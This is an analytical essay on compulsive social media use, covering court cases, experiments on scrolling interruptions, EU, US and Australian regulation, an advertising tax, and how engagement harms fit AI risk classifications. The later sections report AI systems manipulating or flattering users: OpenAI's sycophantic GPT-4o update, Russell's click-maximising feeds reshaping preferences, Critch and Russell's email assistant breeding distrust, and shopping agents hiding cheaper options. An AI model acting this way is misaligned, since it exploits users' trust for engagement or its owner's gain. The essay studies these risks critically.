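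The *Anderson* decision creates a difficulty for people suing platforms. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, Section 230 no longer protects it, but the First Amendment might. Critics of the recent verdicts build on this point by arguing that a company that ranks posts to hold attention is exercising editorial judgement, just like a newspaper editor who chooses a front page to sell more copies. Not all of these critics support the industry. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns readers to consider what they are cheering for.

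In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The Court expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Real feeds combine the two approaches; X's formula, for example, predicts behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights and filters.

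Autoplay seems easier to classify, because it works the same way whatever the next video contains. Critics answer that an endless feed of blank walls would hook nobody, so any harm still depends on what other people posted. That is true, but an injury can have several necessary causes, and the law can hold a company responsible for one of them. The objection is stronger when applied to remedies, because a court order telling a company which posts to rank higher is hard to describe as being only about design.

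Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its design. But according to KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, he repeatedly cited that law and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that he also cited the disadvantage to Meta of restricting features its rivals use. He imposed other measures, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18.

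### Can anyone show that an app harmed one person?

Trials in which people deactivate their accounts estimate average effects, so they can't show whether an app harmed a particular person. Nobody can observe how the young woman in Los Angeles would have grown up without Instagram and YouTube. Her lawyers had to use other evidence to persuade jurors that the apps were a substantial cause of her difficulties.

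Even Ward's high estimates show how hard this is. If 26% of New Mexico's young people with symptoms of depression wouldn't have them without social media, then 74% would have them anyway. So a teenager picked at random from that group would more likely than not have the symptoms without social media. The apps might still have worsened some of those cases, which the 26% doesn't include. But people who sue aren't a random sample. Lawyers look for clients with very heavy use and symptoms that began after it, and the probability that these clients wouldn't have the symptoms without social media could be well above half.

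Blaming a particular feature is even harder. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature will be weaker when researchers test it alone, because the real effect on children comes from the combination. If she is right, a case against autoplay alone would be difficult to prove even if the whole app were harmful.

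A jury's finding adds little to the evidence on how much harm social media causes in general. Jurors hear experts describe studies that researchers can already read, so treating the verdict as new evidence would count those studies twice. Jurors also decide one person's case, and must reach an answer even when scientists would ask for more data.

The trials have revealed more about what companies knew and did than about the harm itself. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath, which no outside researcher can do. Researchers could use that material to study the harm if Meta released the data behind "Late Night Use". They could then check how it defined problematic use and whether the same teenagers were sleeping badly or wanted to cut down.

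## Which remedies reduce the harm, and at what cost?

Letting people limit their own use has the best experimental support. In the 2020 trial by Allcott and colleagues, such limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Pauses that interrupt scrolling look promising, but researchers have tested them only briefly. Different ranking goals, new laws and a tax on advertising could also help people who would never set a limit. There is less evidence for these remedies, and some would have drawbacks for users as well as companies.

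### Limits and pauses

A pause gives the considered self of the two-selves model a chance to stop. In the earlier example, a user with a moreishness p of 0.8 watched four unwanted items per session on average. If short breaks between items cut p to 0.4, the average would fall to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7. The wanted part of the session would stay the same, so utility would rise from 1 to about 4.3, minus any annoyance from the breaks. Breaks could therefore help a lot even if people often ignored them.

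In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of interrupting scrolling on people's own phones for a week. After someone had scrolled through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube for 15 minutes without a break, the study's Android app randomly chose a pop-up suggesting a rest, vibrations that grew stronger, or dark spots that slowly covered the screen. The vibrations and spots reached full strength after three and a half minutes. Once people stopped scrolling, they rated whether the interruption was useful, suited their goals and left them feeling in control. The analysis covers 104 people and 1,294 interruptions.

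| Interruption | Median time until people stopped | Average rating (0 to 1) | Ratings fell noticeably among people who took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 0.48 | 62 seconds |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 0.42 | 66 seconds |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds | 0.39 | 163 seconds |

Meinhardt and colleagues see a trade-off between stopping people quickly and keeping them happy, because ratings of the pop-up fell soonest. But the pop-up also had the best average rating, so the trade-off is only partial. The last column compares sessions that ended at different times, rather than tracking how one person's opinion changed. Someone who badly wants to keep watching will probably both ignore a pop-up and resent it.

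For the people who most need help, blunt interruptions may work better than the subtle ones many designers favour. Impulsive participants rated the pop-up well above the dark spots, while the type of interruption mattered little to the least impulsive. That difference weakened when the researchers included people who hadn't experienced all three interruptions. People with low self-control also stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibration, and this result held up.

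The payments to participants may have increased the pop-up's effect. People earned £0.50 for each questionnaire, which appeared when they stopped scrolling after an interruption. They could tell at once from a pop-up that they could stop and earn money, but perhaps not from a faint vibration. The study also had no group without interruptions, so we can't tell how many people would have stopped anyway. About 14% of the recorded sessions began within five minutes of the previous one. The true rate of quick returns was probably higher, because the app recorded only sessions that lasted at least 15 minutes.

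An interruption can also work well even if nobody would choose it. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) invited 84 young adults to a laboratory to watch YouTube Shorts for up to 30 minutes. After every 20 videos, a five-second screen showed a live picture from the phone's camera, a selfie taken earlier, the person's name, or plain black, depending on the group.

| Screen | Average number of videos watched | Wish to use the app (1 to 7) |
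|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 54 | 4.0 |
| Black | 57 | 5.7 |
| Live camera | 61 | 4.6 |
| Name | 94 | 4.5 |

People who saw the selfie watched the fewest videos and were the least keen to use the app. The black screen did about as well and was by far the most popular. The researchers had meant it as a neutral comparison, but participants said they noticed their dim reflection in it and wondered how long they had been watching. This explanation is uncertain because scores on a self-awareness questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

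All four groups had the same five-second delay, so the difference in results between the name screen and the others suggests that what people see during a pause matters. But this study also lacked a group without interruptions, and each group had only about 20 people. The average person in the black-screen group saw the screen only two or three times, too few to tell whether people would get used to it.

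Voluntary tools also work only if people keep using them. Meinhardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often dismissed timers, turned off reminders or abandoned apps that locked them out. A company could build better tools into its own service, but these can backfire, as the Chinese sleep reminders did when they increased late-night use. A pause is safer if the ranking software doesn't learn from it.

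### Ranking for something other than engagement

A company can change what the feed rewards without asking users to do anything. The simplest way is to add people's considered opinions to the score:

score = predicted engagement + w × predicted satisfaction

Facebook's "worth your time" surveys provide data for the second term. The weight w determines how much engagement the company will give up for a post that people say they value.

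In their Twitter study, Milli and colleagues ranked posts only by what each participant said they wanted to see. The resulting feed had fewer angry and hostile political posts, but it also tended to favour the reader's own political side, so a feed that satisfies people more could narrow what they read. A platform would also have to predict people's answers for billions of posts, whereas the researchers could use participants' real ones.

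Companies have found that such changes can reduce visits. In 2020, the New York Times reported that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", and had tried moving those posts lower in the feed. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that left more of the posts in place and didn't reduce visits.

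The drop in use that a remedy causes may shrink over time. Meta's analysts reported in 2022 that sending some Facebook users far fewer notifications reduced their use at first, but eventually raised both their satisfaction and their use. A team with a three-month target would have abandoned the change because it would have seen only the initial drop.

Managers also usually know much more precisely how much such a change reduces time spent than how much it improves satisfaction, because they measure time spent for every user and satisfaction for only a few. They can easily fix this by surveying more users. Suppose a company asks a random sample of people, just after a session, whether they are glad they spent the time that way. If it gets 50,000 answers in each group of an A/B test, and about 60% say yes, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/50,000), or about 0.3 percentage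 points, so it could reliably detect a change of one point. For a service with a billion users, this would require answers from only about 0.01% of users.

A company should survey users about the whole session, because ratings of single posts don't capture how a feed leaves people wanting more. Training software on users' approval can make it please them in ways that harm them, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed. So even with good survey questions, the company would also need to measure outcomes such as sleep or repeated failed attempts to cut down.

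The evidence for more varied content is weaker. More varied feeds made simulated viewers tire sooner in the work by Xu and colleagues, but raised engagement among real viewers at Netflix. Variety could therefore make a service more tiring or more attractive, depending on whether the company picks items people want. Feeds designed to be kinder do not reliably improve wellbeing either, since the five new rankings in the trial by Stray and colleagues had no measurable effect on it.

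Governments could encourage better ranking without deciding which posts people see. Moehring and colleagues want holdout results to be made public. If those results had to include people's satisfaction with their sessions, a company that raised use while lowering satisfaction would have to disclose it. TikTok's experience suggests that safety fixes should go to everybody, including the holdout group, because its own holdout group went without a protection against harmful videos.

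### What is law, and what is only a proposal?

Several governments have gone further and regulated feeds or accounts directly. The boldest European rules are still proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about compulsive use |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Law | Very large platforms must reduce serious risks and offer a feed without profiling |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Contains rules on addictive design and on checking children's ages |
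| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Services must let users switch off addictive features |
| California's SB 976 | Law, mostly upheld in early rulings | Minors need a parent's consent to get a personalised feed |
| Australia's minimum age | Law, in effect since December 2025 | Major platforms must keep under-16s from having accounts |

The Digital Services Act doesn't mention autoplay or endless scrolling, so regulators must show that a platform has failed to reduce a risk its design creates. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024, saying that its design might stimulate behavioural addictions. Two years later, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok rejected the finding, and companies can contest such findings before the Commission makes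 a final decision. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission is looking into similar questions about Snapchat. Such cases let regulators consider how a whole app works, but they are slow and cover one company at a time.

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would bind companies.

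### An off switch for addictive features

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which covers consumers of all ages. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005, before endless feeds existed. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they pass it, companies will have twelve months to comply.

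Services would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. The second condition matters because intent is hard to prove. A company whose own staff had called autoplay "addictive-like" would struggle to argue it couldn't have foreseen the effect.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that Article 17 of the EU proposal covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, certain interactions with AI, and engagement streaks, which are counters that reward people for using a service every day. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so unfair pressure to keep scrolling could break consumer law even if nobody buys anything.

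Some evidence suggests that turning off features like infinite scrolling helps. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were 21% less distracted when a tool disabled such features. But an off switch helps only the people who use it. Suppose turning these features off saves each person 20 minutes a day. If 5% of users turn them off, the average saving is one minute a day. If the features are off by default and 70% of users leave them off, the average is 14 minutes. People who like autoplay would have to turn it on only once.

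The Commission considered requiring addictive design features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and people's experience of the services. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the Commission has left users to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to stay off until a user turned them on. People who answer consultations aren't typical of the public, but their answers are a better guide to what users want than the number of users who would look for a setting to turn the features off.

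Before the Commission published its text, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, made the related argument that endless scrolling wears people down over time, so rules about individual decisions can't deal with it adequately. This criticism also applies to a switch, because using it is one more individual decision. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could use the switch as a defence. The proposal bans manipulative interfaces in general, but it isn't clear whether a feature that users can turn off could still break that ban.

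Other critics think the proposal goes too far. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a rule about "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. But the lack of clinical evidence is a weak objection to an off switch, because consumer law has never required a medical diagnosis as proof of harm.

The point about scope is better, because almost anything enjoyable will foreseeably lead somebody to overdo it, and a company can't tell from the word "compulsive" how many such people are too many. Regulators could answer this with a measurable test, such as whether a feature lengthens sessions in a randomised trial while making people less glad of the time they spent. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the proposal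 but also think its scope needs work. They note that, despite its title, the proposal would govern shops and other offline businesses too.

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law covers these harms. The TikTok case partly supports their claim, but it also shows how long it can take to enforce existing law.

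A reform separate from the Act would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). For Meta, that would have been almost $10 billion in 2024. The Commission could also investigate and fine companies directly in large cross-border consumer cases for the first time (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). These powers could matter more than the wording of Article 17. German specialists quoted by the Science Media Center think the Act could protect consumers well if regulators enforce it consistently (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*).

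### Prices, advertisements and shopping agents

Article 13 of the same proposal would ban companies from using personal data to set prices in ways that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a child or otherwise vulnerable. Sellers wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. A seller whose software charges desperate people more without labelling them as desperate might therefore escape the ban.

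Article 12 has a similar gap for advertising. It would ban companies from using profiles to target ads at people they know are minors, or using sensitive data, such as health information, to target anyone. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 doesn't include it. Article 12 probably wouldn't protect the problem gamblers in the earlier example, because neither company knew who they were, though the Act's general rules against unfair practices might.

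Articles 26 and 27 cover software that makes contracts for people, including AI shopping agents. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a person using an agent for the first time would have to choose one of three settings:

- The agent asks before making any contract.
- The agent asks only about certain contracts, for example those above a maximum price.
- The agent makes contracts without asking.

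Users could change the setting at any time. An agent that asks for approval would have to state the price and seller. The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, says a duty to provide information should keep agents from becoming "double agents".

Asking users to approve a purchase protects them from buying things they never wanted, but protects them less from biased advice. In the earlier kettle example, a user who approves the purchase sees the $46 price and the seller's name, but not the equally good $40 kettle that the agent left out. An audit would detect this omission better than a confirmation screen would.

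### American limits on feeds for minors

American states have mostly regulated feeds for children, because limits on what adults see would face even stronger free-speech objections. California's 2024 law bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. The law defines this as a feed that selects posts using information about the user. New York passed a similar law the same year and left much of the detail to its attorney general.

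NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the Californian law under the First Amendment. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of it, including the limits on feeds, while the case continued. The judges reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a company's views and others may not, so NetChoice couldn't have the rule struck down for every company. A company could still try to show that its own feed is protected speech. The judges blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on posts by default.

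The judge in New Mexico was more cautious and declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, since one concerned a general law at an early stage and the other a detailed court order against one company.

The law's effects are harder to predict than its legal prospects. A teenager without a personalised feed can still scroll endlessly through posts from accounts they follow. Removing the ranking may therefore change little on older social networks, though the trials with adults suggest it could matter more on TikTok.

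### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia has gone much further. Since 10 December 2025, it has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026, the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

That number shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media. One child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age or watched videos without logging in. The number also doesn't measure any effect on sleep, mood or friendships.

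A ban takes a user's friends off the platform at the same time, which no individual tool can do. If the product market trap described by Bursztyn and colleagues exists among younger teenagers, a ban could help them much more than the deactivation trials suggest.

Australia could therefore provide some of the community-level evidence that Felton wants, but the ban is hard to evaluate because it applied to the whole country at once. Comparing children just under 16 with those just over it would miss any benefit or harm the two groups share. These children go to school together, so a 16-year-old with an account also loses contact with younger friends on the platform. Comparing trends in Australia with those in a similar country without a ban would capture shared effects, although other things could also have changed in either country.

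Platforms may need to check the ages of adults, whom the law isn't meant to restrict. Isolated teenagers may lose the only place where they know people like themselves. Children who watch without an account lose the safety settings attached to one. Once children turn 16, they can use the same endless feeds as everyone else.

### Taxing digital advertising

A tax could change what companies earn from holding attention without the law having to specify any product feature. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, starting with revenue earned in the United States. A company with $10 billion in digital advertising revenue would pay 50% of $9.5 billion, or $4.75 billion. Subscription income would be exempt. Acemoglu and Johnson would tax revenue rather than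 profit because international companies can easily move profits to low-tax countries.

Acemoglu and Johnson want the tax to make companies change their business model, so it must be large enough to make the alternative more profitable. Suppose a platform can earn $100 million from ads or $60 million from subscriptions. Leaving aside the untaxed allowance, a 50% tax would reduce its ad earnings to $50 million, so it would earn more from subscriptions. If subscriptions would bring in only $40 million, it would still earn more from ads.

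In that second case, the tax may barely change the feed. A platform with low running costs profits most from whatever ranking and ad load bring in the most revenue, and a 50% tax doesn't change which design that is. The tax would discourage only projects that cost money. For example, spending $10 million on software that raises ad revenue by $15 million is profitable without the tax but not with it, because the company would keep only $7.5 million of the added revenue.

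The tax would also give companies more reason to remove harmful content, a benefit Acemoglu and Johnson don't discuss. At a 50% rate, removing scam ads or toxic posts that bring in $100 million would cost a company only $50 million after tax. If bad publicity or lawsuits over that material would cost it $70 million, the company would now lose less by removing the material than by keeping it.

Users might lose free services under an ad tax, an objection Acemoglu and Johnson don't answer in detail. They do say that a company could avoid the tax by offering some free content without ads alongside a paid version, as the newsletter platform Substack does. This works less well for a social network, because a fee keeps out subscribers' friends. In the Facebook simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, replacing ads with a fee hardly changed profits but left users worse off. If the simulations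 are right, a 50% tax could push Facebook to make that switch.

But the simulations kept the content the same, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson expect subscriptions to improve it. Their proposal depends on that untested expectation. A smaller tax would avoid much of the risk to free services but would be less likely to change companies' business models.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If people overuse an app mainly because nothing prompts them to stop, it could add pauses and let them switch off autoplay. These remedies will work best if the pauses are on and autoplay is off by default. A tax on advertising would do little to reduce this overuse, because a subscription service can also play the next video automatically.

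If the ranking is the problem, the company has to change what it rewards or which results it uses to approve changes. Long holdout experiments and surveys about whole sessions would help even a well-meaning company, which may have mistaken engagement for benefit. A tax on advertising wouldn't correct that mistake, and a pop-up wouldn't change which videos are recommended.

If the business model is the problem, better measurement isn't enough. A company would still reject a change that it knows makes users happier if the change loses money, as Facebook seems to have done with its stronger "bad for the world" ranking. Making the harmful version less profitable would then require a tax, a fine or court liability. If the rules change for the whole industry, a company also doesn't lose its users' time to a rival by improving first.

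People who stay on an app only because their friends do need a remedy that applies to the group. A ban or an agreement across a school might make it easier for them to leave, but a switch in one user's settings doesn't. Most victims of scam ads aren't using the app compulsively, so the quality term in the ad auction and the threshold for banning suspicious advertisers matter much more to them than autoplay does.

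Regulators don't yet know how much each cause contributes, so they should prefer remedies that would help them find out. The EU could have platforms introduce the off switch in stages, turning addictive features off by default for a randomly chosen half of users and leaving them on for the rest. After six months, it could compare how long people in each half used the service, how many changed the setting, and how many were glad of the time they spent.

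## How do these harms compare with accidents?

Harms from engagement-optimising systems are hard to place in the usual classifications of AI risk. If a feed wastes people's evenings because its designers assumed that people who used it more benefited more, the harm looks like an accident. It no longer looks like one if the company learns of the problem and carries on. These harms are usually milder for each person than a car crash, but they affect far more people and are much harder to count.

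### Where do the classifications put them?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". One cause is a badly chosen measure. Suppose the designer of a cleaning robot notices that it uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

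Viewing time can fail as a training target in the same way. If a company wants to show people videos they value and trains its software on viewing time, the resulting overuse is an accident by this definition. If the company only ever wanted to sell advertising, the code may be identical, but the company intended the extra viewing, so the definition no longer clearly applies.

Amodei and colleagues also give an advertising example, in which software that shows popular ads in larger type makes those ads even more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful. They expected companies to catch obvious faults like this in testing or after bad results, with some temporary loss of revenue. This is reasonable when a fault loses money, but with engagement harms the harmful version often earns more, so the company sees no warning in its results.

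In 2019, analysts mostly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse (unethical use by a person). Swindlers who buy scam ads, for instance, are misusing an ad system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out harms that arise when the technology works as intended and nobody obviously misuses it. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and competition around a technology. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. An engineer who refuses to make a feed harder to stop scrolling probably changes little if a colleague or a rival company will do it instead.

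This structural view can apply to any risk. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that accidents and misuse can also have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort harms to society by who is accountable and what they expected. If a company expects its product to do good but the product does harm, they call the result "worse than expected". If the company expects substantial harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence and allows it, they call this "wilful indifference" and list mental illness among the possible results. In their example, an invented company called X-corp uses automated A/B tests and ends up gaining users by making them create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but an outside auditor can't make sense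 of the testing system and finds no fault, so X-corp continues.

Wilful indifference describes engagement harms better than most of the other categories, but it requires evidence of what people expected. A presentation warning that some teenagers lose sleep shows that whoever wrote it expected harm, but doesn't by itself show that the people in charge expected harm on the scale of a whole society.

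Hoffmann (2025) starts from real incidents in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She found three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). Integration harm occurs when a system works properly but has bad side effects in the setting where people use it.

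Hoffmann's examples of both harm by design and integration harm include recommenders. The examples of harm by design include accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their rankings to favour their own products. One example of integration harm is Amazon's search engine, which ranked products containing vaccine misinformation above accurate ones while performing its normal function of promoting popular, relevant items.

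Hoffmann reserves the term "harm by design" for systems whose developers intend harm. A company that runs an addictive feed to increase viewing, and tolerates the lost sleep, falls somewhere between intentional and unintentional harm. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. Internal documents can provide that evidence, so a feed's classification may change when a court unseals them.

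### Does it stop being an accident once the company knows?

David Krueger, who led the earlier work on hidden incentives, argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) against dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. The piece is about catastrophes, but its argument also applies to feeds. Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have seen it coming, which excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone meant to do harm. Krueger thinks those responsible are usually somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

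Several commenters on Krueger's post replied that accidents can be somebody's fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident blamed many people. Another commenter answered that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it implies that nobody is at fault.

Researchers define "accident" differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for any unintended harm, including harm from a system that performs its task well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits accidents to cases where developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. If a company never checked whether its feed left users worse off, the resulting harm could count as an accident under the first definition but probably not under the second.

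This dispute over a word reflects a substantive question about whether a company's knowledge changes the kind of harm it does. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a scale from law. The table applies that scale to a hypothetical company that ranks videos by viewing time and causes some users to lose sleep.

| What the company knows | Legal term |
|---|---|
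| Nobody could have expected the feed to affect sleep | Accident |
| Outside studies suggest that it might, but the company never checks | Negligence |
| Staff think there is a serious chance of harm, and the company keeps the measure | Recklessness |
| An experiment confirms the harm, and the company keeps the measure | Oblique intent, meaning a known side effect |
| The company wants its users to lose sleep | Intent |

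The scale separates some real cases well. YouTube stopped maximising clicks in 2012, and OpenAI began to reverse its flattering update after three days. Both companies had chosen a poor measure and dropped it, as a responsible company would after an accident. Facebook, by contrast, weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts to avoid losing visits.

Knowing about a harm is not enough to make a company culpable. Every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash, and we don't call that indifference if it has taken reasonable precautions. The company must also have had a better option with acceptable drawbacks. Facebook could argue that the stronger ranking took away posts people wanted to see, and testing that claim would require evidence of what users gained and lost.

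A rule based only on what a company knew would also reward ignorance. If a company could call the harm an accident until its own staff measured it, its lawyers would advise it not to measure. Treating negligence as a separate category reduces this problem, because negligence covers what the company should have found out. Experiments on overuse have been published for years, so a platform with a billion users can hardly claim it was unaware of the possibility.

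Finally, people in a large company don't all have the same knowledge or intentions. The researcher who wrote a worrying presentation may never have met the manager who set the ranking weights. This matters a great deal for blame and punishment but much less for prevention, because replacing viewing time with a better measure takes the same work whoever knew about the problem.

### Is a feed a misaligned AI?

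Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *TASRA*, has long used social media feeds as an early example of misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues something other than what people really want. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that an algorithm told to maximise clicks may learn to show people what they like and also to change them so that their clicks become easier to predict, though nobody at the company asked it to change them. Russell worries that a much more capable machine with an equally careless objective could do far more damage.

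Critch and Russell add that a system rewarded for engagement might learn a kind of racketeering, in which it creates problems that make people rely on it more. In one of their stories, an email assistant gets positive feedback whenever someone sends a reply it suggested. It gets more when it makes people nervous about giving offence, so it gradually teaches them to distrust one another. Its makers later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

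Most of the evidence that recommendation feeds change people's preferences to raise engagement comes from simulations, but Russell's broader point doesn't depend on it. A feed that keeps people watching after they have had enough is optimising for the wrong objective from their point of view, even if their tastes never change.

A critic can reply that the system did what its owner wanted, because engagement sells advertising and the software produced engagement. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a similar pattern as a likely route to bad outcomes from AI, in which the technology gives one group of people what they want at the expense of things they don't care about. Grace therefore finds it unhelpful to sort disasters by whether humans or the AI wanted the outcome.

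The reply is right about some cases, because a system can serve its owner and still harm its users. Critch and Russell recognise this too, and recommend considering at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. In each case, we can ask whether the owner would also have wanted a different result. YouTube's click target eventually worked against the company, since retention rose after YouTube dropped it. The Chinese video app that promoted bedtime reminders got more late-night viewing, the opposite of what the campaign was for. Both are good small examples of the problem that worries Russell.

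Meta's income from scam ads is a poor example of an accident, because the company knew roughly what its software was doing and decided how much of the income to give up. Better methods for making AI follow its owner's wishes would prevent surprises like the bedtime reminders, but they would not help users whose interests conflict with the owner's. They might even harm those users by helping the owner get what it wants more reliably.

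### How the harms differ in practice

The table compares a typical accident, a driverless car crash, with a typical engagement harm, lost sleep from overusing a feed.

| | Driverless car crash | Lost sleep from a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody wants the crash | Nobody wants the lost sleep, but the company wants the viewing |
| Visibility | Obvious at once | Easy to miss, even for the person losing sleep |
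| Time scale | Seconds | Months or years |
| Spread | A few people, sometimes with terrible losses | Very many people, mostly with small losses |
| Reversibility | Deaths and some injuries are permanent | Sleep and habits can recover, but the time is gone |
| Who gains | Usually nobody | The company, and often the user in part |
| Finding the cause | Investigators can examine one event | Researchers have to compare groups of people |

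Accidents are usually faster and easier to see than engagement harms, but there are many exceptions. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people in Arkansas would receive. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong results for more than 19% of recipients. Despite repeated complaints, neither the agency that used it nor the company that supplied it found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. This was clearly an accident, but it was as slow and hard to see as most engagement harms. Engagement harms can also be sudden, as when someone who can't stop betting loses their house in a night.

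The most important difference between these harms and accidents is probably who gains from them, because that determines who will fix the problem. A car company loses money and passengers after a crash, so it has its own reasons to prevent another. A company that profits from overuse usually needs outside pressure to reduce it.

That difference is one of degree, because a company can also profit from risking a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering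 cutting the project.

### What a crash count makes possible

Car safety is easier to measure than the harm from feeds, which has no unit as easy to count as a crash. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can dispute specific points, such as whether the human drivers were comparable.

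Regulators can also act on a defect before it hurts anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports on two recalls that followed, and one of the defects still had no fix at the end of the month.

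By comparison, the European Commission took two years to reach even a preliminary finding about TikTok's design. It had no list of events to work from, since nobody files a report when a user watches for two hours longer than they intended. TikTok knows how many hours people watch, which could serve as the equivalent of miles driven, but there is no agreed equivalent of a crash.

Surveys about whole sessions could provide a rough equivalent, such as regretted hours per thousand hours watched. People's answers would be less reliable than crash reports, and some people would regret time spent on anything. But a count would also let a platform show that it improved people's evenings, much as Waymo can show that its cars prevent injuries as well as cause them. Platforms currently have no convincing way to do this.

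### What do incident databases capture?

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI. It held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 by how the harm came about and found that AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and biased output, played a part in 89, far more than any other mechanism.

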